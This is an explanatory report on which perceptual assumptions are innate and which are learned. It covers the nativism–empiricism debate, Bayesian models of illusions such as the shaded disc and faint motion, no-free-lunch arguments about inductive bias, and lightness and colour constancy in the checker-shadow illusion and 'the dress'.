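# Built-in assumptions and learned knowledge in perception, cognition and artificial world models

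## What it means for knowledge to be built in or learned

The image on the retina is flat, and many arrangements of surfaces and light sources could have produced it. People and animals use assumptions about light, surfaces and objects to settle on one arrangement. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries over which of these assumptions are present before any experience and which are learned from it. Engineers who build machines that model their surroundings now face a similar question.

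The standard example is a shaded disc that is light at the top and darkens towards the bottom. Most people see a bump, but if they turn the page upside down, they see a dent. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below are both bright at the top, so viewers cannot tell from the picture alone which one it shows. Nayar's computer vision lecture *Shape from Shading* uses a larger version, a mound with a crater in its centre that looks like a big crater with a little mound inside it when the picture is flipped. Viewers see both pictures as if the light came from overhead.

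Researchers call this assumption the light-from-above prior. A prior is an assumption about how likely each state of the world is before the viewer considers the present sensory evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if a given state of the world were the true one. For the disc, "bump lit from above" and "dent lit from below" have the same likelihood, because both would produce exactly this picture. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior and likelihood, the interpretation with the higher prior is therefore more probable.

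Turning the page shows that the viewer assumes a direction for the light, but not where that assumption came from. A baby might be born with it, or a child might learn it from years under the sun and ceiling lamps, and the adult would see the same bump either way. Whether an assumption exists and where it came from are separate questions, and evidence that answers one often does not help answer the other.

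### From Locke and Leibniz to the present dispute

John Locke made the classic case against innate ideas in the late seventeenth century. He argued that if some ideas were innate, everyone would hold and use them, but not everyone does. According to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *innate ideas* (2024), Locke also objected that the doctrine encouraged dogmatism and lazy thinking. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied with a book-length commentary, the *New Essays on Human Understanding*. He finished it at about the time Locke died, but according to Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*, it stayed unpublished until about half a century after Leibniz's death. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to expose the figure, but the stone favours it over others. Locke's argument does little to refute this position,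 because a disposition can be present in everyone and still go undeveloped in some.

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz brought the question into the study of vision. In 1867 he described perception as "unconscious inference", in which the visual system reaches something like a conclusion from evidence, but the viewer is unaware of the steps and cannot overrule the result. His example was the sunset, when the sun appears to sink even to people who know that the horizon is moving and the sun is not. Helmholtz nonetheless believed that the visual system learns most of the premises for these inferences from experience, and he contrasted his "empiristic" theory with "nativistic" ones.

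Nativism is the view that important parts of what people know or expect of the world are innate, and empiricism is the view that people acquire such knowledge from experience, using general learning abilities. In the twentieth century the linguist Noam Chomsky revived nativism, arguing against the psychologist B. F. Skinner that behaviourist accounts of learning could not explain how children come to speak.

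Both sides of the modern dispute over innateness accept that some structure is innate. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, point out that something has to explain why human beings learn about their surroundings and rocks do not, and that both sides take this something to be innate. They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, who remarked that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), where he says that everyone he knows accepts both innateness and learning.

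Empiricists and nativists disagree about how many learning systems people start with and how specialised these are. Empiricists hold that there are only a few and that they are domain-general, meaning that the same systems learn a language, the behaviour of objects and the moods of other people. On this view, general learning produces any specialised abilities adults have. Nativists hold that there are many and that a good number are domain-specific, meaning that each serves one subject matter and did not develop from something more general. Margolis and Laurence describe the two views as ends of a continuum, and a theorist can lean towards nativism about faces and empiricism about chess.

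Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes theories near both ends of the range from learned to built-in knowledge. Radical empiricists hold that people build every concept from perceptual input. Supporters of the massive modularity thesis hold that the mind consists of many task-specific modules, which evolved to solve particular ancestral problems such as catching cheats. The core knowledge proposal falls between these views, holding that infants start with a few specialised systems for objects, agents, number and space.

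With this distinction, nativism is compatible with learning. A nativist about faces can agree that people learn each new face, while holding that a system specialised for faces does the learning. So an experiment in which experience changes some ability does not by itself refute nativism about it.

### Three things that could be built in

Different parts of a system can be built in. The first is content, meaning a specific belief or expectation such as "objects persist when out of sight" or "light comes from above". The second is architecture, which determines which parts receive which signals and how many layers the signals pass through. The third is fixed procedures, which are the learning rules that change the system in response to experience and the ways of reading out what it has learned.

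The disc can illustrate all three. A visual system might start with overhead light as a stored default. It might instead have no default but have wiring that combines signals about the direction of gravity with signals about shading, which makes a regularity linking the two easy to find. Or it might start with a rule that adjusts the expected direction of light whenever touch contradicts sight, and a fixed readout that always outputs the interpretation experience has made most probable. Any of these starting points could produce an adult who sees the disc as a bump.

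*Rethinking innateness* (Elman et al., 1996), a book by researchers who model development with artificial neural networks, argues that much confusion comes from assuming that a specialised outcome must have a specialised cause. One example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to an object it sees early on. In the model the book describes, this attachment arises without an inborn picture of a hen, when a crude, nonspecific bias in one part of the network interacts with a general learning system in another.

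They also argue that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate. They sort innate constraints into representations, architecture and timing (when each part of the brain develops), and they identify knowledge with representations, which in a brain consist of specific patterns of connection between cortical neurons. In their view, research on vertebrate brain development made it very unlikely that genes specify those patterns in detail.

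That conclusion depends a good deal on how "innate" is defined. A child's architecture and timing might make the belief that objects persist all but inevitable, given almost any experience of objects. This child would have no innate knowledge of objects under the definition in *Rethinking innateness*, because the connections still had to form through interaction with the world. Many nativists would say the child plainly has such knowledge. The two sides could agree on every fact about the child and still disagree about whether to call its knowledge innate.

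*Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) notes that a single general-purpose mechanism could operate on an inborn, specialised body of knowledge, for instance about grammar. Finding that people reason about language with the same mechanism they use for everything else would therefore not show whether they were born knowing facts about language.

### Two meanings of "innate"

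Throughout this report, "innate" means present or developing without being learned from experience. This definition contains two ideas that researchers often conflate.

On one developmental account, a trait is innate to the extent that it develops in the same way across different environments. The philosopher André Ariew ties this account to the biologist C. H. Waddington's notion of canalization. Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys, where a deep valley keeps the ball on course even when it is disturbed. For Ariew, a trait is more innate when its valley is deeper.

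The other idea is that a trait is innate if no psychological process, such as conditioning, perception or inference, produced it, so the explanation of how it arose is biological. Philosophers call this psychological primitiveness, and Khalidi (2015) lists it beside canalization among recent accounts of innateness.

A trait can be universal and still be learned. People in every environment believe that water quenches thirst, and they presumably all learned it by drinking. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives this example, from the philosopher Stephen Stich, along with the reverse case. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly acquired new personality traits when an iron rod went through the front of his brain. He did not learn those traits, yet nobody would call them innate. Richard Samuels, who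 developed the account based on primitiveness, had to add that an innate trait must also develop under normal conditions for the species.

Stich's example implies that we can learn little about the origin of the light-from-above prior from how widespread it is. Nearly every sighted child grows up with light from overhead, so nearly everyone would have the prior whether it was inborn or learned.

Calling a trait "the same across environments" also requires specifying which environments. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends rather little on the songs of other males, so it looks innate by that measure, but it is quite sensitive to how females respond during courtship. The song sparrow's song depends heavily on other males. Which species has the more innate song therefore depends on which influence experimenters vary, and they cannot vary influences they have not thought of.

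Scientific training does not seem to protect against the confusion. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave scientists and laypeople short descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song was fixed in development, typical of the species and useful to the bird. Scientists were as willing as laypeople to call the song innate based on any one of these properties. The sample of scientists was fairly small, and both groups answered more systematically when the experimenters prompted them to reflect.

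Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson surveyed 26 proposed definitions of innateness and kept eight as workable. Two of the eight are insensitivity to environmental change during development and insensitivity to it afterwards, and a trait can have one without the other. William James thought most human instincts were innate yet adjustable, because they start a behaviour that habit then takes over and reshapes. Learned traits can also be hard to change, as with a French accent, which few adults can lose. Helmholtz thought most unconscious inferences were learned, even though the viewer's knowledge could not dislodge them.

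Colombo applies these distinctions to the light-from-above prior, often presented as a model case of innate knowledge, and finds that the literature conflates whether the prior is rigid with whether any learning process could have produced it. On rigidity, he cites adults whose assumed light direction shifted after touch contradicted what they saw, and concludes that the prior is not innate in the developmental sense. That conclusion does not follow from this result, because a prior that every infant developed regardless of lighting could still be corrected in adulthood. Colombo also cites studies of children, which are more relevant, although a change with age could reflect either maturation or experience.

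### Perceptual constancy, inductive bias and world models

Perceptual constancy means seeing an object's colour, lightness, size or shape as stable while the image it casts changes. White paper carried from sunlight into a dim room sends far less light to the eye but still looks white. A friend walking away casts a shrinking image but does not seem to shrink. Unlike the disc, where one picture supports two perceptions, constancy involves many different images leading to the same perception. This requires the visual system to separate the object's own properties from the effects of lighting and viewing distance, which are not labelled separately in the image.

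An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose a child hears the word "ball" only for three round, red things. The word could mean either round things or red things. A child who assumes it means round things has a bias towards shape. The term comes from machine learning, where it covers content, architecture and learning rules. An inductive bias need not be built in, since a learner can pick one up from earlier learning. Every learner has one. Even Elman and colleagues, who reject inborn representations, state that all their network models have prior constraints of some sort.

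A world model is an internal model that represents the state of the world and predicts how it will change, including in response to actions. The usual starting point is *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a model. The thinker translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction. A designer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building and testing several. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before they arrived.

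Craik held that a model shares a "relation-structure" with its object but need not look like it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies as the tide does, and so produced the right water levels. Craik added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it is not the thing it imitates. *What are mental models?* credits the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with giving a similar account of reasoning earlier, in 1896.

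Craik thought natural selection was the best way to understand how the ability to model had developed, and he expected the model to draw on knowledge of past events, but he did not say how much of any particular model an animal starts life with. Engineers who build world models have to decide how much to build in. They can build in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects, or let a network find objects in its training data if it can.

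### Which evidence bears on which question

Researchers have attacked the two questions with several kinds of evidence, and few kinds serve both equally well.

| Kind of evidence | Does the assumption exist? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of image formation | Proves that a viewer needs some assumption, without showing which one people use | Silent |
| Experiments on adults | Strong: illusions reveal the assumption and can measure its strength | Weak, because adults bring decades of experience |
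| People whose visual experience changes | Compares what they see before and after the change | Shows what experience can alter, and what late-sighted people see with little visual history |
| Comparisons between cultures | Tests how widespread an assumption is | Differences point towards experience; similarities are ambiguous where environments are alike |
| Experiments with infants | Tests for it early in life, though looking times need interpretation | Limits the time available for learning without ruling learning out |
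| Animals raised in controlled surroundings | Tests for it in that species | Strongest, since the experimenter can withhold the relevant experience |
| Artificial networks | Shows whether a trained network behaves as if it held the assumption | Shows that given data and a given learner are enough, which leaves open whether animals learn that way |
| Engineering comparisons | Not about animals | Shows whether building an assumption in helps a machine, and at what cost |

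## Theory: why images need assumptions

The light that a patch of surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on the patch and on how much of it the surface reflects. For matte surfaces under one distant lamp, Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, write this as a product:

luminance = reflectance × shading

The luminance of a patch, meaning the light that reaches the eye from it, is the product of its reflectance and its shading. Reflectance is the fraction of light that the surface sends back, which is high for white paper and low for coal. Shading is the light arriving at the patch, which depends on the strength of the lamp and the angle at which the surface faces it. A luminance of 30 units could come from a pale surface that reflects 0.6 of 50 units or from a dark one that reflects 0.1 of 300. The viewer cannot recover the two factors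 from their product without assuming something about surfaces or lamps.

Shape and size are ambiguous in the same way. A tilted circle and an upright ellipse can cast the same outline on the retina, and a ball fills the same part of the view as another ball twice as wide and twice as far away.

Adelson and Pentland illustrate the choice with a theatre workshop. A customer brings in a picture of grey panels that seem to zigzag in depth and asks for a stage set that will look identical. The painter offers to paint nine grey shapes on a flat sheet for $193. The lighting designer would project nine custom spotlights onto a blank sheet for $278, and the metalworker would cut and bend odd shapes that line up from a single viewpoint for $155. A supervisor who can call on all three proposes painting a square of metal with strips of two greys and folding it into a zigzag, for $47. (The bill omits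 the lamp and some of the paint, which would bring it to $62 at the listed prices.) All four sets would match the picture, but people who look at the picture see the supervisor's version. The prices represent the assumptions, because common operations are cheap and unusual ones are expensive.

Sculptors have exploited a further ambiguity since antiquity. They carve bas-reliefs far flatter than the figures they depict, yet from the front these seem to have full depth. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that this works for any matte surface seen from far enough away. If f(x, y) is the depth of the surface at each point of the picture, then every surface of the form

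λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

can produce the same picture, where λ stretches or flattens the depth and μ and ν tilt the whole surface. The sculptor also has to adjust the surface's reflectance and move the lamp. Even the shadows then match. More pictures from the same viewpoint under other lamps would not help, because the two objects share their entire set of possible pictures.

### What a moving viewer can find out

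These results mostly concern a viewer who stands still, which the American psychologist James J. Gibson thought was the wrong case to study. As people walk about and turn their heads, the light reaching them changes in regular ways. Gibson called the structured light arriving at a point of observation the ambient optic array. When someone walks towards a door, the door fills more of the array. Other features stay the same however the person moves. For example, the upper half of the array, which is mostly sky, remains brighter and less cluttered than the lower half. Gibson argued that animals evolved to pick up such information directly, without inference or recourse to past experience.

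The geometry partly supports Gibson. Belhumeur and colleagues note that two images can be enough to determine the shape of a rigid object that moves relative to the viewer, if it is near enough for perspective to matter. If the object is so far away that perspective effects vanish, the viewer needs at least three images, and small movements do not determine its depth. They rendered a normal head, a flattened one and an elongated one, turned by 5, 7 and 3.5 degrees respectively, and the pictures were nearly identical.

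Movement removes a great deal of ambiguity, but the viewer still has to assume that the object is rigid. An object that changed shape while the viewer walked past could produce the same two images as a rigid one. Size also remains ambiguous, because a world twice as large, crossed at twice the speed, would give the same changing images.

Another of Gibson's critics, the British psychologist Richard Gregory, pointed to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations while the image stays constant. He concluded that the brain must be choosing between hypotheses. Gibson replied that such drawings are artificial and tell us little about ordinary seeing. But the waterfall illusion occurs in natural scenes, when someone who has stared at falling water sees the rocks beside it drift upwards. The vision scientist David Marr objected that Gibson had badly underestimated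 how much processing it takes to detect the constant features.

Gibson's bright sky is the same regularity that the light-from-above prior describes. Gibson placed it in the environment and said that animals are attuned to it, whereas a Bayesian would say that the visual system has a prior. Under either account, one can ask how the animal acquired this attunement or prior, and Gibson's answer was evolution.

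### Bayes' rule and the shaded disc

Bayes' rule states how a prior and present evidence should combine:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis about the scene and d is the data, in this case the image. P(h) is the prior and P(d | h) is the likelihood. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the viewer has taken the image into account. P(d) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

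The shaded disc from the previous section, bright at the top, makes a convenient example. Suppose that light can come only from above or below, and that the viewer gives light from above a prior of 0.8. Suppose also that the viewer gives bumps a prior of 0.6 and dents 0.4. The numbers are invented, but both preferences are real. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, report that people's bias towards seeing solid shapes as convex holds over a range of shapes, sizes and tasks. If shape and lighting are independent, the viewer can multiply the two priors:

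| Scene | Prior | Likelihood of a disc bright at the top | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posterior for a bump is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. Turning the page upside down makes the disc bright at the bottom, so the last two rows now apply, and the posterior for a dent is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. The viewer should be less sure of the dent than of the bump, because the preference for bumps now works against the assumption about light. A viewer with no assumption about light would give each direction a probability of 0.5, and would put the probability of a bump at 0.6 whichever way up the page was. The preference for bumps alone therefore cannot explain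 why the disc switches from a bump to a dent when the page is turned.

Suppose the viewer now touches the disc, and what they feel is nine times as probable for a dent as for a bump. Multiplying by 0.1 for the bump and 0.9 for the dent gives 0.048 and 0.072, so the posterior for a bump falls to 0.048 / 0.12, or 0.4, and the viewer should now favour a dent. Sight and the priors together had favoured a bump by 6 to 1, so touch evidence of 5 to 1 for a dent would not have been enough to reverse the conclusion. Touch changes the conclusion about this disc but not the priors, so the next disc starts from 0.8 and 0.6 again unless the viewer also learns something general from this one.

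People see either a bump or a dent, not a mixture, so a model also needs a decision rule to turn a posterior of 0.86 for a bump into a single interpretation. The simplest rule always picks the most probable interpretation. Mamassian, Landy and Maloney, in *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Perception*, found that people gave varying answers to the same shaded picture, and so assumed that viewers choose each interpretation with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. Here, viewers would report a bump 86% of the time. This rule does worse on average than always picking the bump, but people and other animals often behave this way.

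An ideal observer is a theoretical device that makes the best possible use of its evidence and priors. Its guesses are the best on average but can still be wrong about an unusual scene, so some illusions may result from a good strategy.

### Why faint motion looks slow

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, applied this idea to puzzling errors in how people see motion. A moving pattern of stripes looks slower at low contrast than at high contrast, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Contrast can also affect perceived direction. A narrow rhombus sliding horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both.

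Their model has two main assumptions. Measurements of the image are noisy, and slow motion is more probable than fast motion, with no motion the most probable of all. Low contrast makes the likelihood wider, meaning that a broader range of speeds fits the image about equally well, so the prior has more influence on the result. For stripes moving in one direction, and ignoring random error in the particular measurement, their equation reduces to

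estimated speed = true speed × E / (E + r)

where E is the strength of the signal in the image, which grows with the square of the contrast, and r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. If E is nine times r, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third makes E equal to r, and the estimate drops to half the true speed.

Explaining the rhombus also requires the aperture problem. Someone watching a straight edge through a small window can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge. Each edge of the rhombus is therefore compatible with many velocities, which form a line on a graph of horizontal against vertical speed, and the true velocity is where the lines for the different edges cross. In a narrow rhombus the edges are nearly parallel, so the lines run close together for a long way, and some slower, diagonal velocities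 fit almost as well as the true one. When the image is faint, the prior for slowness tips the estimate towards these. The lines for a fat rhombus cross at a wide angle, so no slower velocity fits well.

Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint moving rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to set a cursor to the direction of motion they saw. The model fitted the answers closely with r as its only adjustable number. Varying r over a hundredfold range changed the size of the predicted error but not its pattern, and no value of r made thin rhombuses easier to judge than fat ones. Earlier explanations needed one rule for combining the edges of thin, faint shapes and another for other shapes.

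The model fit other data less well. It did not reproduce exactly how apparent speed varies with contrast until Weiss and colleagues added a function for how the visual system registers contrast. They also adjusted r by hand for each experiment and said they had no direct evidence for the prior. In an accompanying commentary, *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, Geisler and Kersten (2002) judged that slow speeds probably are more common, but called the particular distribution an educated guess.

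### Choosing priors after the fact

This exposes Bayesian models to a serious objection. A modeller who is free to choose the prior, the likelihood and the decision rule can reproduce almost any illusion. If faint objects had looked fast, someone could have proposed a prior for fast motion. Adelson and Pentland admit that they chose their workshop prices "to make the story come out right".

The trouble is partly mathematical, because different combinations of prior and likelihood can give the same posterior. In the disc example, prior odds of 6 to 1 for a bump and touch evidence of 9 to 1 against it gave a posterior of 0.4. Prior odds of 2 to 1 and touch evidence of 3 to 1 would also give 0.4, so someone who saw only the viewer's answers could not tell which pair was right. Mamassian and colleagues met a version of this problem when they varied the contrast of their pictures. Their model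 matched people's answers only if the spread of the priors changed with the contrast, and they acknowledged that a distribution that depends on the picture is not really a prior.

Defenders reply that priors can be measured independently of the illusion they are meant to explain. One way is to measure both the variability and the bias of people's judgements. The variability indicates how wide the likelihood is, and the prior can then be inferred from the size of the bias. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) reviews work that applied this method to speed. The work confirmed a preference for slow motion, but the prior had much heavier tails than the bell curve Weiss and colleagues had assumed, and it differed noticeably between people. If priors were free inventions, the method could not have shown that the assumed prior had the right direction but the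 wrong shape. *Where is the light?* (2009) describes a comparable measurement for the direction of light.

Researchers can also check a prior by measuring the world. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment in which people judged lines of uncertain orientation, and their judgements were biased towards vertical and horizontal. The experimenters inferred the prior from those judgements and found that it matched the distribution of orientations in a collection of photographs, where vertical and horizontal edges were also the most common. A similar check on the slow-motion prior is harder, because the speed of an image on the retina depends on how the eyes, head and body move as well as on what the world contains.

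This reply seems strong to me where someone has made the measurements, but weak for the many priors supported only by a single illusion. It also doesn't show where priors come from, since natural selection and individual learning would both tend to produce priors that match the environment.

### No learner without a bias

A learner cannot avoid priors by starting with no preferences and letting experience decide. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on cases they have not yet seen, if performance is averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight.

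For example, suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds. A forager has tried two kinds and found both edible, so two worlds remain, which differ only in whether the third kind is edible. Averaged over these two worlds, a forager who expects the third kind to be like the others is right half the time, and so is one who expects the opposite. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a general version of this result by the same kind of counting. It also considers a statistician who tries to be neutral by giving every possible rule the same prior probability. With that prior, the third kind of mushroom still has a 50% chance of being edible. If there were more kinds, every untried one would stay at 50% however many the forager had tasted.

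Testing the learners on data held out from training does not avoid the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that comparing methods this way, as scientists often do, must itself correspond to a bias towards some kinds of world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that learning methods can be justified, although some readers conclude the opposite from the theorems. They accept that any procedure working from data alone must have an inductive bias, but point out that many standard methods take their assumptions as a separate input, which the user chooses for each problem. Such a method can be justified relative to those assumptions.

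The theorems support nativism less than they may seem to. They average over every conceivable world, including worlds with no order, whereas the actual world is fairly regular. They imply that a successful learner needs some bias that suits its world, but this could be a general preference for simple patterns rather than an assumption about light or objects. Such a preference would still be a real assumption, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses, partly because what counts as simple depends on the language the learner uses to describe the patterns.

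### Inherited and acquired priors

A learner needs an unlearned bias to start learning. Colombo argues that Bayesian models do not favour nativism, even though they put priors at the centre of perception. A prior comes before the present evidence, but it can come from earlier experience. Nativists and empiricists can both describe whatever structure people start with as priors and still disagree about which priors evolved and which were acquired.

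The calculation for the disc gives the same result for an innate prior and a learned prior of the same strength. Imagine one child born with a prior of 0.8 for light from above, and another born with no favoured direction. The second child handles objects while looking at them, learning their shape by touch and then the direction of the light from their shading. Kersten and colleagues describe something like this as opportunistic learning, in which the visual system learns from the rare occasions when a scene is not ambiguous. Suppose seven of the first eight objects are lit from above. If the child began by treating every possible frequency of overhead light as equally probable, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.8, that the next one will be too. Both children then assign a probability of 0.86 to the shaded disc being a bump.

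The second child did start by assuming that overhead light has some steady frequency, so that past cases are a guide to new ones. Statisticians call this kind of assumption, a prior about priors, a hyperprior. Colombo relies on models with several layers of priors, in which only the most abstract layer is built in and the learner fills in the more specific ones from experience. Based on these models, Colombo denies that the light-from-above prior is innate in the sense of having no psychological explanation. The models show that a general learner could acquire this prior, but not that children do.

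Colombo makes the converse point against empiricists, some of whom welcome Bayes' rule as a single learning method for every subject. Exact Bayesian calculation is too slow for realistic problems such as learning the meanings of words, so a brain would have to approximate it, and different approximations suit different tasks. One common method, Gibbs sampling, needs all the data at once and must start again when more arrive. Another, the particle filter, takes in data one item at a time, and in one comparison it matched how people learn new categories especially well. A Bayesian can therefore propose specialised learning mechanisms as easily as general-purpose ones.

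Colombo also recalls that some 25 years earlier, enthusiasts similarly claimed that artificial neural networks had transformed the dispute between nativists and empiricists. In Colombo's view, Bayesian models have a more modest advantage. Modellers have to write down which hypotheses the learner considers and how probable each one is at the start, so other researchers can see exactly what a model assumes and argue about where those assumptions came from.

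## Experiments on adults: illusions and constancies

Researchers can find out what people take for granted by studying mistakes that nearly everyone makes about a picture. They draw a picture that fits more than one scene, ask people what they see, and work out which scene would make the answer correct. A shared error suggests a shared assumption rather than just noisy eyesight. Some other process might cause the same error, so researchers also change one feature of the picture at a time and check whether the error changes as the assumption predicts.

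### The checker shadow

In 1995 the American vision scientist Edward Adelson, co-author of the workshop story, published a drawing of a green cylinder standing on a board of light and dark grey squares. The cylinder casts a soft shadow across the board. A dark square outside the shadow is labelled A, and a light square inside it is labelled B. The two squares are the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter. Bach's online version, *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, has a cover that hides everything except the two squares, which then look equal.

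Suppose that 100 units of light fall on the bright part of the board and 40 on the shadowed part, and that square A reflects 0.2 of its light and square B reflects 0.5. Both squares then send 20 units to the eye. If the visual system estimates the light falling on each square and divides the 20 units by that estimate, it gets 20 / 100 = 0.2 for A and 20 / 40 = 0.5 for B. People see roughly this, a dark square in bright light and a pale square in dim light. Researchers say that the visual system discounts the shadow.

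To do this, it has to find the shadow. The Perceptual Science Group at MIT, where Adelson worked, describes several clues in the drawing. B is lighter than the squares next to it, which lie in the same shadow, so it is probably a light square. A is darker than its neighbours, so it is probably a dark one. The shadow has a blurred edge, unlike the painted squares, and the visual system tends to ignore gradual changes in light. The drawing also shows the cylinder that casts the shadow.

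The corners where four squares meet are another clue that the pattern is painted, because light and dark swap places across both of the lines that cross there. A shadow falling across a painted edge would darken both sides but leave the lighter side lighter, so it could not produce this double swap.

The same process gives the right answer in ordinary scenes. White paint reflects about 85% of the light that reaches it and black paint about 5%. If a black door stands in sunlight of 1,000 units and a white wall in a hallway receives 50, the door sends 50 units to the eye and the wall 42.5. A light meter would give the door the higher reading, but people still see a black door and a white wall. This is called lightness constancy. The MIT group therefore counts the illusion as a success of the visual system, whose job is to identify surfaces rather than measure light.

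### Explanations from early filtering

Some researchers think the checker-shadow illusion can be explained without the visual system estimating the lighting. Many cells early in the visual system respond to light in a small central area, but less strongly when light also falls around it, so their output depends on the contrast between a patch and its surroundings. Such cells would respond more strongly to B, which has dark neighbours, than to A, which has light ones. Shapiro et al. (2018) argue that simple computations on the image easily explain Adelson's figure, and object to its continued use as an example of inference and experience.

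Several drawings are hard to explain with the simplest filtering accounts. In Adelson's "snake" illusion, identical grey diamonds sit on light and dark bands, and the diamonds on the dark bands look much lighter. Changing the shapes along the borders between the bands nearly removes the effect, although nothing that touches the diamonds has changed. David Knill and Daniel Kersten drew the same pattern of grey gradients inside two different outlines. It looks like two identical cylinders when the outline is curved, and like a brick painted in two shades when the outline is straight. *Adelson's tile and snake illusions* (2005) attributes the snake and related illusions to an error in judging the illumination, as Helmholtz did for simpler contrast effects.

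Other drawings are harder for the inference account to explain. Adelson made a flat pattern of grey patches look folded, so that two identical patches seemed to receive different amounts of light, and the difference in their apparent lightness tripled. Dejan Todorović then rearranged the pattern so that no folded surface could plausibly explain it, and many people saw an illusion nearly as strong. Viewers apparently do not need a coherent interpretation of the whole scene to see the illusion. They might just use the corners as a cue to which patches to compare with each other.

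Both accounts rely on an assumption about light. In 1971 Edwin Land and John McCann proposed Retinex, a model that keeps the sharp changes in an image, discards the gradual ones and rebuilds the picture from what remains. Retinex never represents a lamp or a shadow, but its procedure assumes that light varies gradually and paint varies abruptly, and it gives correct answers only where that is true. It fails on a folded card, where the light can change as sharply as the paint does. A successful filtering explanation would therefore show that the visual system's assumption about light is built into its wiring or procedures instead of held as an explicit estimate.

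### Colour constancy and the dress

Light also varies in colour. Daylight ranges from bluish in the shade to yellowish near sunset, and the light from incandescent bulbs is yellower still. Colour constancy normally hides these changes, and people notice it mainly when it fails, for example when a new shirt looks different at home than it did in the shop.

Late in the afternoon of 7 February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale photographed a blue dress with black lace in an English shop. When the overexposed photograph appeared online, many people saw the dress as blue and black, while many others saw it as white and gold on the same screen. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed 13,417 people online in two rounds, a year apart. In the first round, 59% reported having first seen white and gold, and 27% blue and black.

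In the photograph known as "the dress", the cloth is pale blue, which could mean white cloth in bluish shadow or blue cloth in strong yellowish light. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) argue in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* that the photograph is unusually ambiguous because the colours of the dress, and the average colour of the background, vary along the same line from blue to yellow as daylight does. When other researchers rotated the colours away from this line, observers no longer disagreed about what they saw.

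Witzel and colleagues asked 31 people to adjust a disc on a screen to match the cloth of the dress, then its lace, and finally the light they thought was falling on it. People who chose a bluer light saw a yellower dress. The correlation was -0.39 across everyone and -0.72 after a statistical procedure removed outliers. The researchers trust the stronger correlation because estimating the colour of light is difficult and some participants may have matched the light in the background by mistake. The weaker one is the safer guide, since it does not depend on deciding whose answers to leave out.

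Other evidence supports this. In *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, observers adjusted a ball inserted into the photograph until it looked like a white ball in that scene. When the ball was in the foreground, people who saw a white dress tended to make the ball bluer than people who saw a blue dress did. In *#TheDress*, Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) scrambled the photograph to remove information about the lighting, and the difference between 24 white-gold viewers and 24 blue-black viewers shrank.

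These results are correlations, or show only that lighting information matters, so people might see white first and infer a bluish light afterwards. To test this, Witzel and colleagues showed 20 new participants the dress on a woman standing in shadow or in direct sun before showing them the original photograph. They chose the backgrounds so that simple contrast would push the apparent colour in the opposite direction from the lighting. The earlier picture still influenced the colours people saw in the original, so assumptions about light do affect colour perception.

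Why people differed in their assumptions is less clear. Wallisch reasoned that early risers see more daylight and late risers more yellowish artificial light, and predicted that early risers would more often see white and gold. They did, in both rounds, and late risers were more likely to think the light in the photograph was artificial. But Witzel and colleagues also asked people to adjust a disc on a black background until it looked grey. Someone who generally expects bluish light should choose a bluish grey, yet the settings did not correlate with the colours people saw in the dress (r = -0.02). Witzel and colleagues concluded that people differ in how they interpret this one photograph, not in their general expectations about light.

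The survey is far larger, but it measures sleeping habits, not the light people have seen. Even a firm link between sleeping habits and how people saw the dress would not show whether experience or inheritance was responsible. Wallisch notes that genes strongly influence whether someone is an early riser, and cites a twin study of the dress in which genes accounted for about a third of the variation in what people saw. Those genes could act by influencing when people sleep.

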